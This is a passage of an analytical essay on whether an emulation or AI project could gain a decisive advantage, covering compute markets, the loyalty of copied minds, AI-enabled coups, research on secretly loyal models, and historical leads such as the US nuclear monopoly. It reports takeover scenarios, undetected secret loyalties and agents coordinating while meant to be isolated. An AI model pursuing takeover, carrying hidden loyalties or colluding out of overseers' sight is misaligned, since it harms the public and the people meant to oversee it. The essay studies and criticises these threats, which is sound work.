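Suppose the supply of computing is fixed in the short run, and everyone else spends the same total on it whatever the price. If the project buys half of the world's computing, the others must share the remaining half for the same money, so the price doubles and the project pays as much as all buyers together paid before. If it buys nine-tenths, the price rises tenfold and the project pays nine times that earlier total. In general, a buyer that takes a share *f* pays f/(1 − f) times the earlier total.

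This is a problem for Shulman's argument, which starts when ems are only slightly cheaper than people. At that point, doubling the price of hardware would make an em nearly twice as expensive as an engineer. A project could still buy the hardware, since it cannot hire a million human experts at any price, but the ems would cost more than they earned. The project would do better to start with a modest amount of hardware and make its ems ten or a hundred times more efficient before trying to buy most of the supply, though it would lose some of its time lead while doing so.

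The market for computer memory shows how little supply can respond to higher spending within a year. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main working memory of computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, almost entirely because prices rose. Shipments grew only about 4%. AI companies did get more memory, but largely because other buyers got less, and shipments of phones and personal computers fell by about 20%.

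A sudden buyer would also find that suppliers have already promised much of what they will make. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, found AI companies and cloud providers signing contracts that last three to five years. Even a project with plenty of money might have to persuade existing customers to give up supply they have reserved.

OpenAI's request for 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs that become chips) a month is close to a test of what happens when one buyer wants a very large share. The trade publication DIGITIMES compared the request with the output of the two large Korean memory makers. Samsung made 600,000 to 650,000 wafers a month and SK Hynix about 500,000. The request came to as much as 40% of the world's production, and analysts in Seoul thought it unrealistic in the near term. Contrary Research's *Is the memory shortage intentional*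 adds that the figure was a target for 2029, when the factories should be larger. The announcement alone still helped to push prices up.

A project can buy a lot of hardware, but it would struggle to do so quickly, cheaply and in secret. It would largely avoid these difficulties if it already controlled a lot of hardware when its software improved, because it could move machines from serving customers to research instead of buying more.

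### Renting for a few weeks

James Miller's guest post, "Billion Dollar Bots", suggests another way to avoid buying the hardware, which is to run an em on rented computers. The group in his post pays $300 million to use $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, mostly at times when other customers do not need them.

If the group instead bought computers for the same $300 million and used them for four years, it would get more than three times as much computing in total, ignoring electricity. However, the rented machines would finish their work in six weeks if they ran without a break, and in that time they would do ten times as much as the bought ones. In Shulman's equation only hardware multiplied by time counts towards knowledge, so renting is poor value for research in general, but good value for someone who needs an answer before a rival gets one or who needs a machine too big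 to buy.

In a 2012 discussion of Shulman's post, *[SEQ RERUN] Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, readers thought it obvious that ems would run on computing time bought by the second. One of them replied that this depends on whether ems need custom hardware. If they do, there may not be many suitable machines to rent, and the frontrunner would have to order its own.

Miller's numbers also give a rough length for the warning he expected the world to have. His group pays $300,000 an hour for an em that thinks at a tenth of human speed, which is $3 million for each hour of human-level work. To compete with an engineer who costs $50 an hour, the em would have to become 60,000 times cheaper. If better software made it 1,000 times cheaper, computers would still need to become 60 times cheaper. If the price of computing halved every 18 months to two years, that would take roughly nine to twelve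 years.

Governments and chip makers would therefore have years to prepare before the scenario Shulman described could begin. Miller himself expected governments to spend trillions. Secretly buying the world's server farms makes sense only if the first good em is already cheap, as it would be after a late breakthrough in neuroscience.

### The quarrel over economics

Hanson called Shulman's post "a basic economic confusion". He argued that selling ems for more than they cost would make the frontrunner rich, but that rich groups have no special advantage at finding further wealth. Others with money could also pay for research, and a project that is good at making ems is not necessarily good at making cheaper ones.

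Yudkowsky replied that whoever has the cheapest ems gets the cheapest research. The frontrunner would get its researchers at the wholesale price while everyone else paid retail, and he expected this advantage to keep growing.

Hanson answered that Yudkowsky had forgotten *opportunity cost*, which is what an owner gives up by using something instead of selling it or renting it out. Suppose an em costs $40,000 a year to run and an employer would pay $100,000 a year for its work. If the frontrunner keeps this em for its own research, it gives up $100,000 in rent. A rival pays $100,000 for a human engineer, so the frontrunner's research is no cheaper. Hanson added that if buying from yourself at wholesale prices were a large advantage, firms would form huge cooperatives to do it, whereas conglomerates, which own many different businesses, are usually more efficient when they split up.

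The point about opportunity cost is correct accounting if the frontrunner could rent out one more em for $100,000. But Hanson himself expected the market to accept ems slowly. Until it did, an em kept for research would cost the project only its hardware. Even afterwards, the rental price would fall as the project rented out more ems, so the millionth would bring in less than $100,000.

More importantly, Hanson was comparing the cost of each researcher, whereas Shulman's equation depends on the number of researchers. A rival might pay as much per engineer as the frontrunner and still be unable to find a million engineers.

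The frontrunner could rent its ems to banks and accountants but refuse to rent them to other em projects. Hanson's case would be much stronger if the frontrunner rented them to everyone, because its rivals could then hire ems to help them catch up.

The comparison with conglomerates is fairly weak because conglomerates often combine largely unrelated businesses, whereas em researchers would be improving the product they are made of. Hanson allowed an exception for firms that save a lot by doing several things within one company. Protecting a valuable secret is a common reason to keep work in-house, and Yudkowsky noted that many information companies sell a service while keeping their source code private.

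Shulman's own reply relied on this secrecy. He argued that if only one project knows how to make cost-effective ems, it can get far more research per dollar than anyone else, because it can rent hardware and run expert ems on it. Hanson suspected him of assuming that groups save up wealth because they expect a war. Shulman answered that a company interested only in profit would also wait before selling the technology. Intellectual property is hard to protect, so the company would soon lose control of the technology after selling it, and competition would cut its returns. If it spent some time on improvements first, it would have a far more valuable product.

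This is the best argument in the exchange, but it works only as long as the secret lasts. Suppose a rival builds its own cost-effective em after a year. With *r* at 0.5 and hk = 1, the frontrunner's ems will by then be 1.5 times as efficient as they were at the start, which is no more than a useful lead. With *r* at 1 and ten times the hardware, they would be 22,000 times as efficient. We cannot determine from economic principles about cost and trade which of these is closer to the truth.

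Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* makes a case close to Hanson's. An AI deciding whether to improve itself is like an investor looking for the best return, and it will often do better to work for others and buy what it needs. Only an AI with free equipment could spend all its time improving itself, and laboratories do not have much equipment. An AI running on stolen computers would probably spend no more than 10% of its resources on basic research.

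That is a sensible limit for a project that has to cover its own costs, but it is not enough to support Hanson's conclusion. In Shulman's equation, using only a tenth of the hardware for research makes everything take ten times as long but changes nothing else. A project that gets its hardware from a government would not face the limit.

### Borrowing, and whether lenders would get their money back

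Miller raised a different objection, that the leading firm's income gives it no financial advantage if its rival can borrow freely. Suppose firm A has a cost-effective em and firm B does not. A can earn more from an extra dollar than B can, but B can still borrow as much as it likes if investors expect it to make a profit in the long run.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the frontrunner would win because of its profits, but a much weaker one to Shulman. B lacks a working design, and in Miller's own example getting one takes a lot of time as well as capital. B could use borrowed money to bid for hardware, which would at least raise the price A pays. But investors would lend to B only if they thought it would survive, and a large lead for A would make them doubt that.

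AI companies have so far been able to borrow on a very large scale, as Miller would expect. In September 2026 The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* described a wide range of companies borrowing to pay for AI chips and data centres, despite rising interest rates and growing scepticism among investors.

Shulman accepted Miller's point, provided that lenders expect the law to protect them. A firm that wanted to fund a secret burst of self-improvement could promise absurdly high interest. But if it succeeded, it would be too powerful for any court to make it pay, so its creditors would have to trust it to repay them. The firm would also need to approach lenders without alerting a government that might seize the project.

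This is a problem for Shulman's plan as well as Miller's. Lenders who understood the plan would have little reason to lend, since they would lose their money if the project failed and might not get it back if it succeeded. The project would have to borrow from people who thought it was an ordinary business.

Lenders now often ask for the hardware as security. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion loan to Elon Musk's company xAI. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over its cluster of 200,000 AI chips and rent it to other companies until they recover their money. McNulty doubts this would be easy, because a cluster's value depends heavily on the team that keeps it running. The arrangement protects lenders in an ordinary bankruptcy, but it would not help much if the borrower had become powerful enough to defy the courts.

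### From cheap research to control

Shulman described the last step in his comments under Hanson's post. He imagined a country that holds a large fraction of the world's computers and secretly develops ems, using carefully chosen people. Some of the ems take control of military robots and vehicles, and others watch the population, so that rebellion is hopeless. A foreign attack would mean nuclear war, as it would today. The remaining ems do billions of years' worth of research, and within days they begin building what the country needs to extend its control worldwide.

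The claim that this would happen "within days" needs far more support than the rest. Shulman's equation describes software running on existing computers and leaves out factories, mines and power stations. He suggested elsewhere in the comments that automated nanotechnology might double its output in much less than a week. Without something like that, the country would soon have excellent weapon designs but might need years to build the weapons.

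Shulman also described a version that needs far less manufacturing. The ems could use their money and shared aims to lobby governments and make deals with powerful individuals around the world. They could hire people to do physical tasks for them, or force people to do so by making them wear cameras, microphones and remote-controlled bombs.

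## 2008 to 2011: Whether copies of one mind would stay loyal to one another

The plans that Shulman described in 2008 need a very large workforce that keeps secrets and does not turn on its employer. This is difficult for human organisations. If each of 1,000 employees has an independent 1% chance of betraying a project, at least one almost certainly will.

In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman proposed staffing the project with copies of a few able people who share an ideology. The project would soon have millions of workers who start with exactly the same aims. He thought this would be an easy way to build cartels with an "utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

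An ordinary cartel is fragile because each member can gain by cheating the others. If copies stayed loyal, a cartel of copies would not have this weakness, and the project could grow a millionfold and still act in unison. Hanson's exception for a powerful cartel would then apply to the project he thought so unlikely.

### How a project might keep its copies loyal

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, called such a workforce a *superorganism*, meaning a group of related ems who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The project would choose people for their loyalty as well as their skill, then put copies of them through psychological tests and staged situations, inspecting the emulation software while they ran. Shulman had written in 2008 that the project could also test some copies to destruction. Once it had an em it trusted,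 it would save that em's state and make its workers from the saved copy.

Experience might still change a worker's values. To counter this *value drift*, Shulman proposed deleting each copy after a limited time and starting a fresh one from the saved state. That time could still feel long to the em. Few people change their basic loyalties in six months, and an em running a thousand times faster than a person would experience six months in under four and a half hours.

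All this is easier with ems who do not mind deletion, and Shulman thought some people already hold suitable views. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. On that view, deleting a copy may erase little more than the memories it has formed since the saved state, much like forgetting a night of drinking. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person would survive a machine that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person would die. Shulman admitted that this question is about a successor, not two copies living side by side. Other ems might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers sometimes accept death.

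The tester could restore an em to its earlier state and repeat a test, and the em would remember nothing of the last attempt. But a disloyal em that expects tests has good reason to act loyally in all of them. Inspecting the software would help only if the project could recognise disloyalty in a simulated brain, and it might have working ems long before it knew how to do that.

Because a thousand fresh copies of one em in the same situation will mostly do the same thing, the chance of a betrayal may stay close to the 1% for a single person. But if the tests miss something, all thousand copies may turn on the project together. The project could reduce the danger of a joint betrayal by copying several different people and having them watch one another, though it would lose some unity.

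### What a superorganism would gain

Shulman expected ems who accept deletion to be much more productive. People work badly when tired, distracted or bored, and not at all when asleep. An owner could save an em when it is at its best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thought this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. That is plausible, since a person with a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the time.

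A superorganism could also test training methods on an enormous scale by teaching a million copies in different ways, testing them, and using the best as the starting point for the next round. It could try software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery, though most of these changes would harm the copies. In 2008 Yudkowsky had called a milder version of such experimentation in Hanson's scenario "completely unethical". Hanson did not think it obviously wrong to experiment on a willing em.

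The improved ems would then be very tempting to steal. If they copied themselves freely, their wages would fall towards the cost of their hardware, and whoever had paid for the trials would get little back. An ordinary company would have to rely on patents and copyright, but members of a superorganism would choose not to make extra copies because they would share its interest in the profits.

Shulman concluded that superorganisms would probably come to dominate any unregulated market for em labour. In a market where most ems earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, even a modest advantage would let one group outbid the rest. Countries that banned superorganisms would risk falling behind countries that allowed them.

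His most striking example is a war in which one of two powers can completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. For ordinary people that would be a disaster, since each faces a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism it would be much like the daily deletion of copies, because the survivors could replace the dead as soon as they had new hardware.

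The example is a good reason to doubt that nuclear deterrence would work on a superorganism, but it makes recovery look too easy. Retaliation on that scale would also destroy most of the computers the ems run on, and a first strike that completely destroys the enemy would leave little for the winner to capture. Growing back tenfold takes 3.3 doublings, which is a little over three months if the economy doubles every month, but about 50 years if it doubles every 15 years, as it does now. Meanwhile, a third power that stayed out of the war would be far ahead.

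Shulman also saw potential benefits. Copies of one trusted em could staff a whole police force, with as many as one officer for every other resident. The force could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or protect a liberal constitution, but it could equally well maintain a permanent dictatorship.

Two countries that distrust each other could use the same methods to enforce a treaty. Each would contribute ems to a joint team of inspectors, which would run inside a program whose code both sides could read. The team could send only short, public messages, so that no member could hide secrets in them. Any member could report a violation. The program would regularly restore the inspectors to their saved states, so they would forget any military secrets they had seen.

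This would remove a serious obstacle to arms control, the risk that inspectors may be spies, but it would not help inspectors find a data centre that nobody had told them about. If it worked, rivals could form a reliable cartel, and perhaps eventually a singleton, without any of them having to win the race.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson replied briefly in the 2008 comments and at length in a 2011 post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. In 2008 he asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight or ideologues split into factions.

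Twins are weak evidence about ems, since they share genes but not memories and can't be reset every evening as ems can. But the objection has some force, because people with identical values can still have conflicting aims. Two copies who each want above all to be rich will compete for the same money. A commenter under the 2011 post pointed out that ems who all believed the individual comes first would gain little from agreeing about it. Shulman's plan requires ems who put the group first, which is easier to arrange because the project has to find only a few such people and can then copy them.

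The risk of factions is harder to dismiss, because people who want the same thing often fight over how to get it. Shulman expected his ems to settle disputes by something like a vote and to enforce the result. He also thought they would know that a split could bring about the ruthless competition they were trying to prevent. But many human revolutionaries have split despite having votes and strong reasons to stay united. Ems who are repeatedly reset to a common starting point would at least have less time to form factions.

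Hanson also argued that a project seeking profit would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". Shulman called this "a big if". He thought a chief executive might choose close friends or relatives, because ems that could act as a cartel would bring in much higher profits.

If the project selected for loyalty, it would have to accept somewhat less skill. Suppose skill follows a bell curve and only 20 of 1,000 candidates are loyal enough. The best of those 20 will typically be 1.9 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2 for the best of all 1,000. A company with dozens of rivals might not accept that loss of skill, so Hanson's point is fairly strong for companies. It is much weaker for governments, and he agreed that one could imagine an economically powerful Stalin running such a project.

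In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argued more generally that shared values weaken as groups get larger. The parts of a single brain share values more fully than the members of a family do, and a firm is more united than a nation. He doubted that a large mind keeps its values in something like a small file that could be copied unchanged into every part. Parts that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, and finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of effort.

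These comparisons are weaker evidence against loyalty among copies than they seem. Distant relatives cooperate less because they share fewer genes, and a growing firm has to hire people with different aims. But the millionth copy of an em starts out just as similar to the original as the first copy did. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, all descended from one cell, and they mostly work together, although cancer cells do not.

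Hanson's better point was that creatures with identical values can still coordinate badly. A million loyal copies have to find out what the others are doing and divide up the work. But a project can do this quite inefficiently and still keep its secrets and stay united against outsiders.

Resets are a more serious problem for Shulman's argument. An em that spends months on a job learns things it cannot fully write down, and there may be no easy way to merge what a thousand copies have learned into one mind. If the project keeps only one version, that em may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman's paper allows for new saved states after an em has learned something useful, so the project could keep several hundred specialists, but it would then have to check the loyalty of each one separately.

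Hanson added that evolution and culture have long been adapting human minds to work in loyal teams, so pushing ems further in that direction would probably make them less mentally agile. This is speculative, but less agile ems would innovate less, which would matter most in a long competition. A project that needed complete loyalty for only a year or two might well accept slower innovation.

Hanson's most important objection was that contracts, property and trade would give ems most of the same gains. Before copying itself, an em could agree that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long lived with a similar threat, since they might starve if their land did not produce enough food. Ems would need property rights in any case, to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other ems. Hanson accepted that all the workers in some jobs might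 be copies of one highly trained em, and that these copies would find it a bit easier to agree with one another, but he saw no particular reason to expect much more unity on larger scales.

This is a strong reply to Shulman's claim that superorganisms would dominate the economy. If contracts secure most of the gains from short-lived copies, complete devotion may add little advantage. But the reply does little to answer his claim about a takeover, because contracts depend on courts, and a project planning to overthrow the government cannot sue a worker for revealing the plan.

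Shulman had already argued against Hanson's picture of a peaceful market in a 2008 guest post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations". He imagined millions of programmers, all copies of one em called Alice, living in a Google server farm. A new programming language makes them obsolete, and Google wants to replace them with copies of another em, Bob. If the Alices fight back, humans may lose the hardware they own. If they don't resist, somebody has found a way to make ems obedient enough to accept the death of their whole group, and could use such ems to take over the world.

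The argument is clever but does not quite work, because a person may honour a terrible contract and still refuse to join a coup. Hanson was probably right that finding ems who accept such contracts would take much less selection than finding ems completely devoted to a group. Still, the market he described would be full of ems who accept death peacefully, and a project looking for loyal workers could start with them.

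### Copies of AI models

Today's AI models already have much of what Shulman wanted from brain emulations. Developers can copy and restore them exactly, and can shut down a copy without asking it. Copies that keep no memory from one task to the next also have little chance to drift.

Identical copies can still pursue different goals, because customers give them different instructions. Two copies of one model may bargain against each other, one for a buyer and the other for a seller.

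Several groups have tested whether copies cooperate when nobody tells them to. A common test is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100%. When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the reported similarity rose, six of the nine switched from never cooperating to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and never at 100%.

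The models that cooperated mostly did so for selfish reasons. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Both plan to cooperate, but one considers defecting. If the other would make the same switch with probability *b*, the defector can expect b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b points. This is less than the 2 points from cooperating whenever *b* is above one half, so a selfish player should cooperate with one that is similar enough. Kundu and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning often followed this argument and rarely mentioned the welfare of the group.

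This kind of cooperation is a poor substitute for loyalty, because it lasts only while each copy believes the others will act as it does. It also became much harder with more than two players. Some models cooperated after the researchers told them the similarity score came from random coin tosses, so an outsider might pass as a copy.

Similarity can also make coordination harder. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were copies of the same model, but did not let them communicate. Copies usually did well in two-player games that reward making the same choice. Several small open-weight models did very badly when the two players needed to choose differently, because both copies tended to pick the same option. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in nearly all the two-player games. The failures fit Hanson's point about similar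 minds coordinating badly, but a project could largely avoid them by numbering its copies and telling each one what to do.

Loyalty between copies may depend more on what they have been told to value than on whether they are copies. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four copies of a model play 20 rounds of another game. In each round, every copy received 10 points and could put some of them into a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally. When told to put the group first, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round if they knew the other players were copies of themselves. When the copies were told to maximise their own points, this knowledge made no significant difference to how much Sonnet 4 contributed, and it led Llama 4 to contribute less.

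Training also matters. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that 25 models playing a ten-round prisoner's dilemma had cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%, and that one could predict a model's rate from the company that made it. A developer could presumably train copies to cooperate. Outside such games, the evaluation group METR found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had communicated and worked together on a large scale when they were supposed to be isolated.

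A developer planning a takeover would need its copies to obey the same person, but not to care about one another. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed many helpers, and some coups have failed because soldiers or officials refused to take part. AI systems that could do the helpers' work would remove that check.

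The three authors distinguish open loyalty from secret loyalty. A head of state might openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his orders. An insider at an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model, and that model could pass the loyalty on to later models it helped build. The authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and outsiders to check models for secret loyalties.

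Such checks may not be easy. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models without detection by auditors who see only the model's answers. The paper also mentions a leading model in public use that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That is far from helping someone seize power. The experiments are more worrying, because an army or ministry that bought a model might have no better way to check it than those auditors had.

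## 2014: Bostrom on the gap between projects, and Christiano's objection

Even a project whose copies are perfectly loyal needs time to use them before a rival has something as good. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked how much time it would have. He compared the frontrunner's lead with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly matching people to far surpassing them.

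If the takeoff lasts only hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another one starts, and could then have a decisive strategic advantage. If the takeoff lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will ever be overwhelmingly ahead. Bostrom thought a takeoff of intermediate length could go either way.

Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and still end up very unequal. Bostrom imagined a takeoff that lasts one year and a frontrunner that starts six months before the runner-up. Each project takes nine months to reach *crossover* and another three to reach strong superintelligence. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* explains crossover as the point where most further improvement comes from the AI itself. The frontrunner finishes in month 12, while the runner-up reaches crossover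 only in month 15 and finishes in month 18. For six months the frontrunner has the only strong superintelligence, and Bostrom thought it could use that time to disable its competitors permanently.

The example assumes that the runner-up learns nothing from the frontrunner. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, pointed out that before crossover most of the frontrunner's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is then improving about as fast. Bostrom's frontrunner would need to keep its six-month lead while it still depends heavily on other people's work.

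### From a time lead to a capability ratio

If capability doubles every D and the frontrunner leads by a time L, then at time t the frontrunner's capability is 2^(t/D) and the runner-up's is 2^((t − L)/D). The ratio between them is 2^(L/D), so the same time lead gives a much larger advantage in a faster takeoff, where D is shorter.

| Time lead | Capability doubles every 12 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
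|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| 36 months | 8 times | 4,096 times | 69 billion times |

The last figure is unrealistic, since no project could double every month for three years without hitting some limit. But a six-month lead can be barely noticeable or enormous, depending on how fast the projects are growing.

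If growth speeds up, the ratio depends on how many doublings the frontrunner has completed in the last L months. Suppose that in Bostrom's example capability doubles every three months before crossover and twice a month afterwards. When the frontrunner reaches crossover, it has doubled twice in the past six months and is four times as capable as its rival. Three months later, it has doubled seven times in the past six months and is 128 times as capable, though its lead is still six months. Bostrom compared this to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens once the first rider starts down the other side.

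Grace noted that a project might also pull ahead by growing faster than its rivals for a while, without a head start or a sudden jump. If two projects start level, and one doubles its capability every five months while the other takes six, the faster one will be four times as capable after five years.

In 2019, AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* addressed the separate question of whether a rival would still need six months once everyone's research speeds up.

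### What widens or narrows the gap

Bostrom expected imitation to be the main force holding a frontrunner back. Followers can copy its ideas cheaply, especially where patents and copyright are weak. A government might also tax the frontrunner heavily, confiscate its work or break it up as a monopoly.

But he thought a larger lead could also make the frontrunner harder to imitate. A project that falls too far behind may no longer understand what the frontrunner is doing, or may lack the systems needed to run the new methods, much as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. A frontrunner with a large lead might also be able to sabotage its competitors and stop leaks.

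An AI might grow and keep secrets more easily than a company, because its parts need not have interests of their own. Bostrom pointed out that it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. This is a version of Shulman's argument about loyal copies, and it has the same weakness of assuming that somebody has made the parts loyal. Bostrom conceded in a note that an early AI, like a finished em, could be especially easy to steal.

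Bostrom thought that even a rival that can watch the frontrunner closely might take many months to switch to a better approach. A participant in Grace's reading group objected that anyone with access to the code could just run it. Another answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might suit only the frontrunner's computers. These reasons support some delay, but hardly one of many months if the rival has similar computers.

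More competitors also reduce the lead, but Bostrom observed that the effect is weak. If the projects' finishing dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year, the winner of two projects will be 13.5 months ahead on average. With ten projects the average lead is about six months, and with a hundred it is still more than four. The dozens of competing groups that Hanson expected would therefore not produce a near tie unless they also copied each other.

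### How long earlier leads lasted

Technological leads used to last much longer. Bostrom's examples include silk, which China alone produced for more than two thousand years, and porcelain, which Europeans learned to make about a thousand years after the Chinese. By contrast, the video game Dance Dance Revolution took one year to spread from Japan to Europe and North America.

For a closer comparison with AI, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The lags he gives mostly agree with the historical dates, but several depend heavily on what counts as finishing. An ICBM is a missile that can reach another continent, and MIRV technology lets one missile carry several warheads to different targets.

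| Technology | First | Second | Lag given by Bostrom | Lag on another definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months | 9 months, to the Soviet test of 1953 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | 10 months, to the first American in orbit |
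| ICBM | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Soviet Union ahead by 15 months, by first successful test |
| MIRV | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | |

Bostrom's table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, but his 36-month lag fits only the 1955 test. He explains in a note that the bomb tested in 1955 was the first Soviet one to get most of its power from fusion.

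Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. That is a fair reading, but the sample is smaller than it looks because the three short lags all come from one contest over large rockets. The same Soviet design served as a missile and launched both the first satellite and the first person into space. The races also involved two very large states, each desperate not to fall behind. A company racing against a government, or against a company with a tenth of its money, might have a quite different lead.

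Bostrom thought that mathematical discoveries might be a closer parallel to AI, because they need no new factories. Academics published two of the main ideas of modern cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but a British intelligence agency had known them since the early 1970s. This supports Shulman's claim that organisations can keep technical secrets for years. But the agency made no great use of either idea, which shows that a secret lead may do little for its owner.

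The atomic bomb is another example of how a lead can shrink. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes within about two months to two years, and that spying probably saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Without spying, the Soviet Union might have been five or six years behind instead of four.

Some of the leaks came from efforts to keep the project secret. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a report on the project. One sentence revealed a detail about how nuclear reactors can stall, and the government cut it from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned which detail the Americans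 wanted to hide.

From this history, Ord inferred that an AI project with security as good as that of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory would still have rivals close behind it. The Soviet case does not quite support this. A spy sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret bomb research in September 1941, about when American scientists received it, yet the Soviet Union tested its first bomb almost eight years later. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and very little uranium, and the country was fighting off an invasion. The Americans spent two-thirds of their money on building plants, which spies could not steal. Ord's inference is more convincing for AI projects that already have similar computers, because they could use a stolen idea at once.

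### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months. Bostrom considered two ways it might have used them to create a singleton. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. Or it could have used the bombs to negotiate a much stronger United Nations, which would then have held the nuclear monopoly itself.

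For most of this time, however, the United States had very few bombs. The US Department of Energy published stockpile figures in 1993. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of historical statistics, gives higher figures.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

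The arsenal was weaker than even these numbers suggest. In early 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. Assembling one required a specially trained team, and delivering it required a bomber that could get through Soviet air defences.

The capability ratio reveals little about whether a frontrunner could conquer its rival. In 1947 the ratio was infinite, because the Soviet Union had no bombs, but the United States could not have conquered it with 13 bombs, or with 32. A frontrunner needs enough weapons to conquer its rival, as well as more than the rival has. By that standard the United States had its best opportunity around 1950, after its monopoly had ended, when it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had only a handful. Bostrom allows for this when he says that the advantage may have lasted for some time after 1949.

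Hardly anyone knew how large the U.S. nuclear stockpile was. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control. He said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. This secrecy would have made serious public debate about using the monopoly difficult.

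The government did try to bargain. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have given up its bombs, and an international agency under the United Nations would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto over nuclear matters, so none could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and rejected the plan.

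Stalin also had a good alternative, because Soviet scientists were already working on their own bomb, and by October 1945 spies had passed on a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to accept permanent terms from the frontrunner, so it is hard to turn a temporary lead into a negotiated world government. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, President Truman expected the nuclear monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage and did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react against it.

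Some prominent people wanted to use force. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, seems to have supported threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept the Baruch Plan. The mathematician John von Neumann went further and favored striking first. According to *the abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum discussion, he believed that Soviet spies already had many details of the bomb and that war would be inevitable once the Soviet Union had its own arsenal, so a first strike would prevent a more destructive war later. When people suggested bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he reportedly answered, "I say why not bomb them today?" Bostrom suspected that von Neumann might have said this partly to impress anti-communist officials.

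Von Neumann was right about the spies but wrong that war was inevitable. Bostrom wrote that conquering the world by nuclear war, even during the monopoly, would have done almost unthinkably large moral, economic, political and human harm. The Soviet army could also have responded by invading Western Europe, which the Americans had just spent years liberating.

Some US officials also overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, expecting it to take a decade, and a government that believes its lead is safe has no reason to do anything drastic. An AI project could make the same mistake, or it could attack because it wrongly thinks a rival is about to catch up.

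### Why an AI might act where people held back

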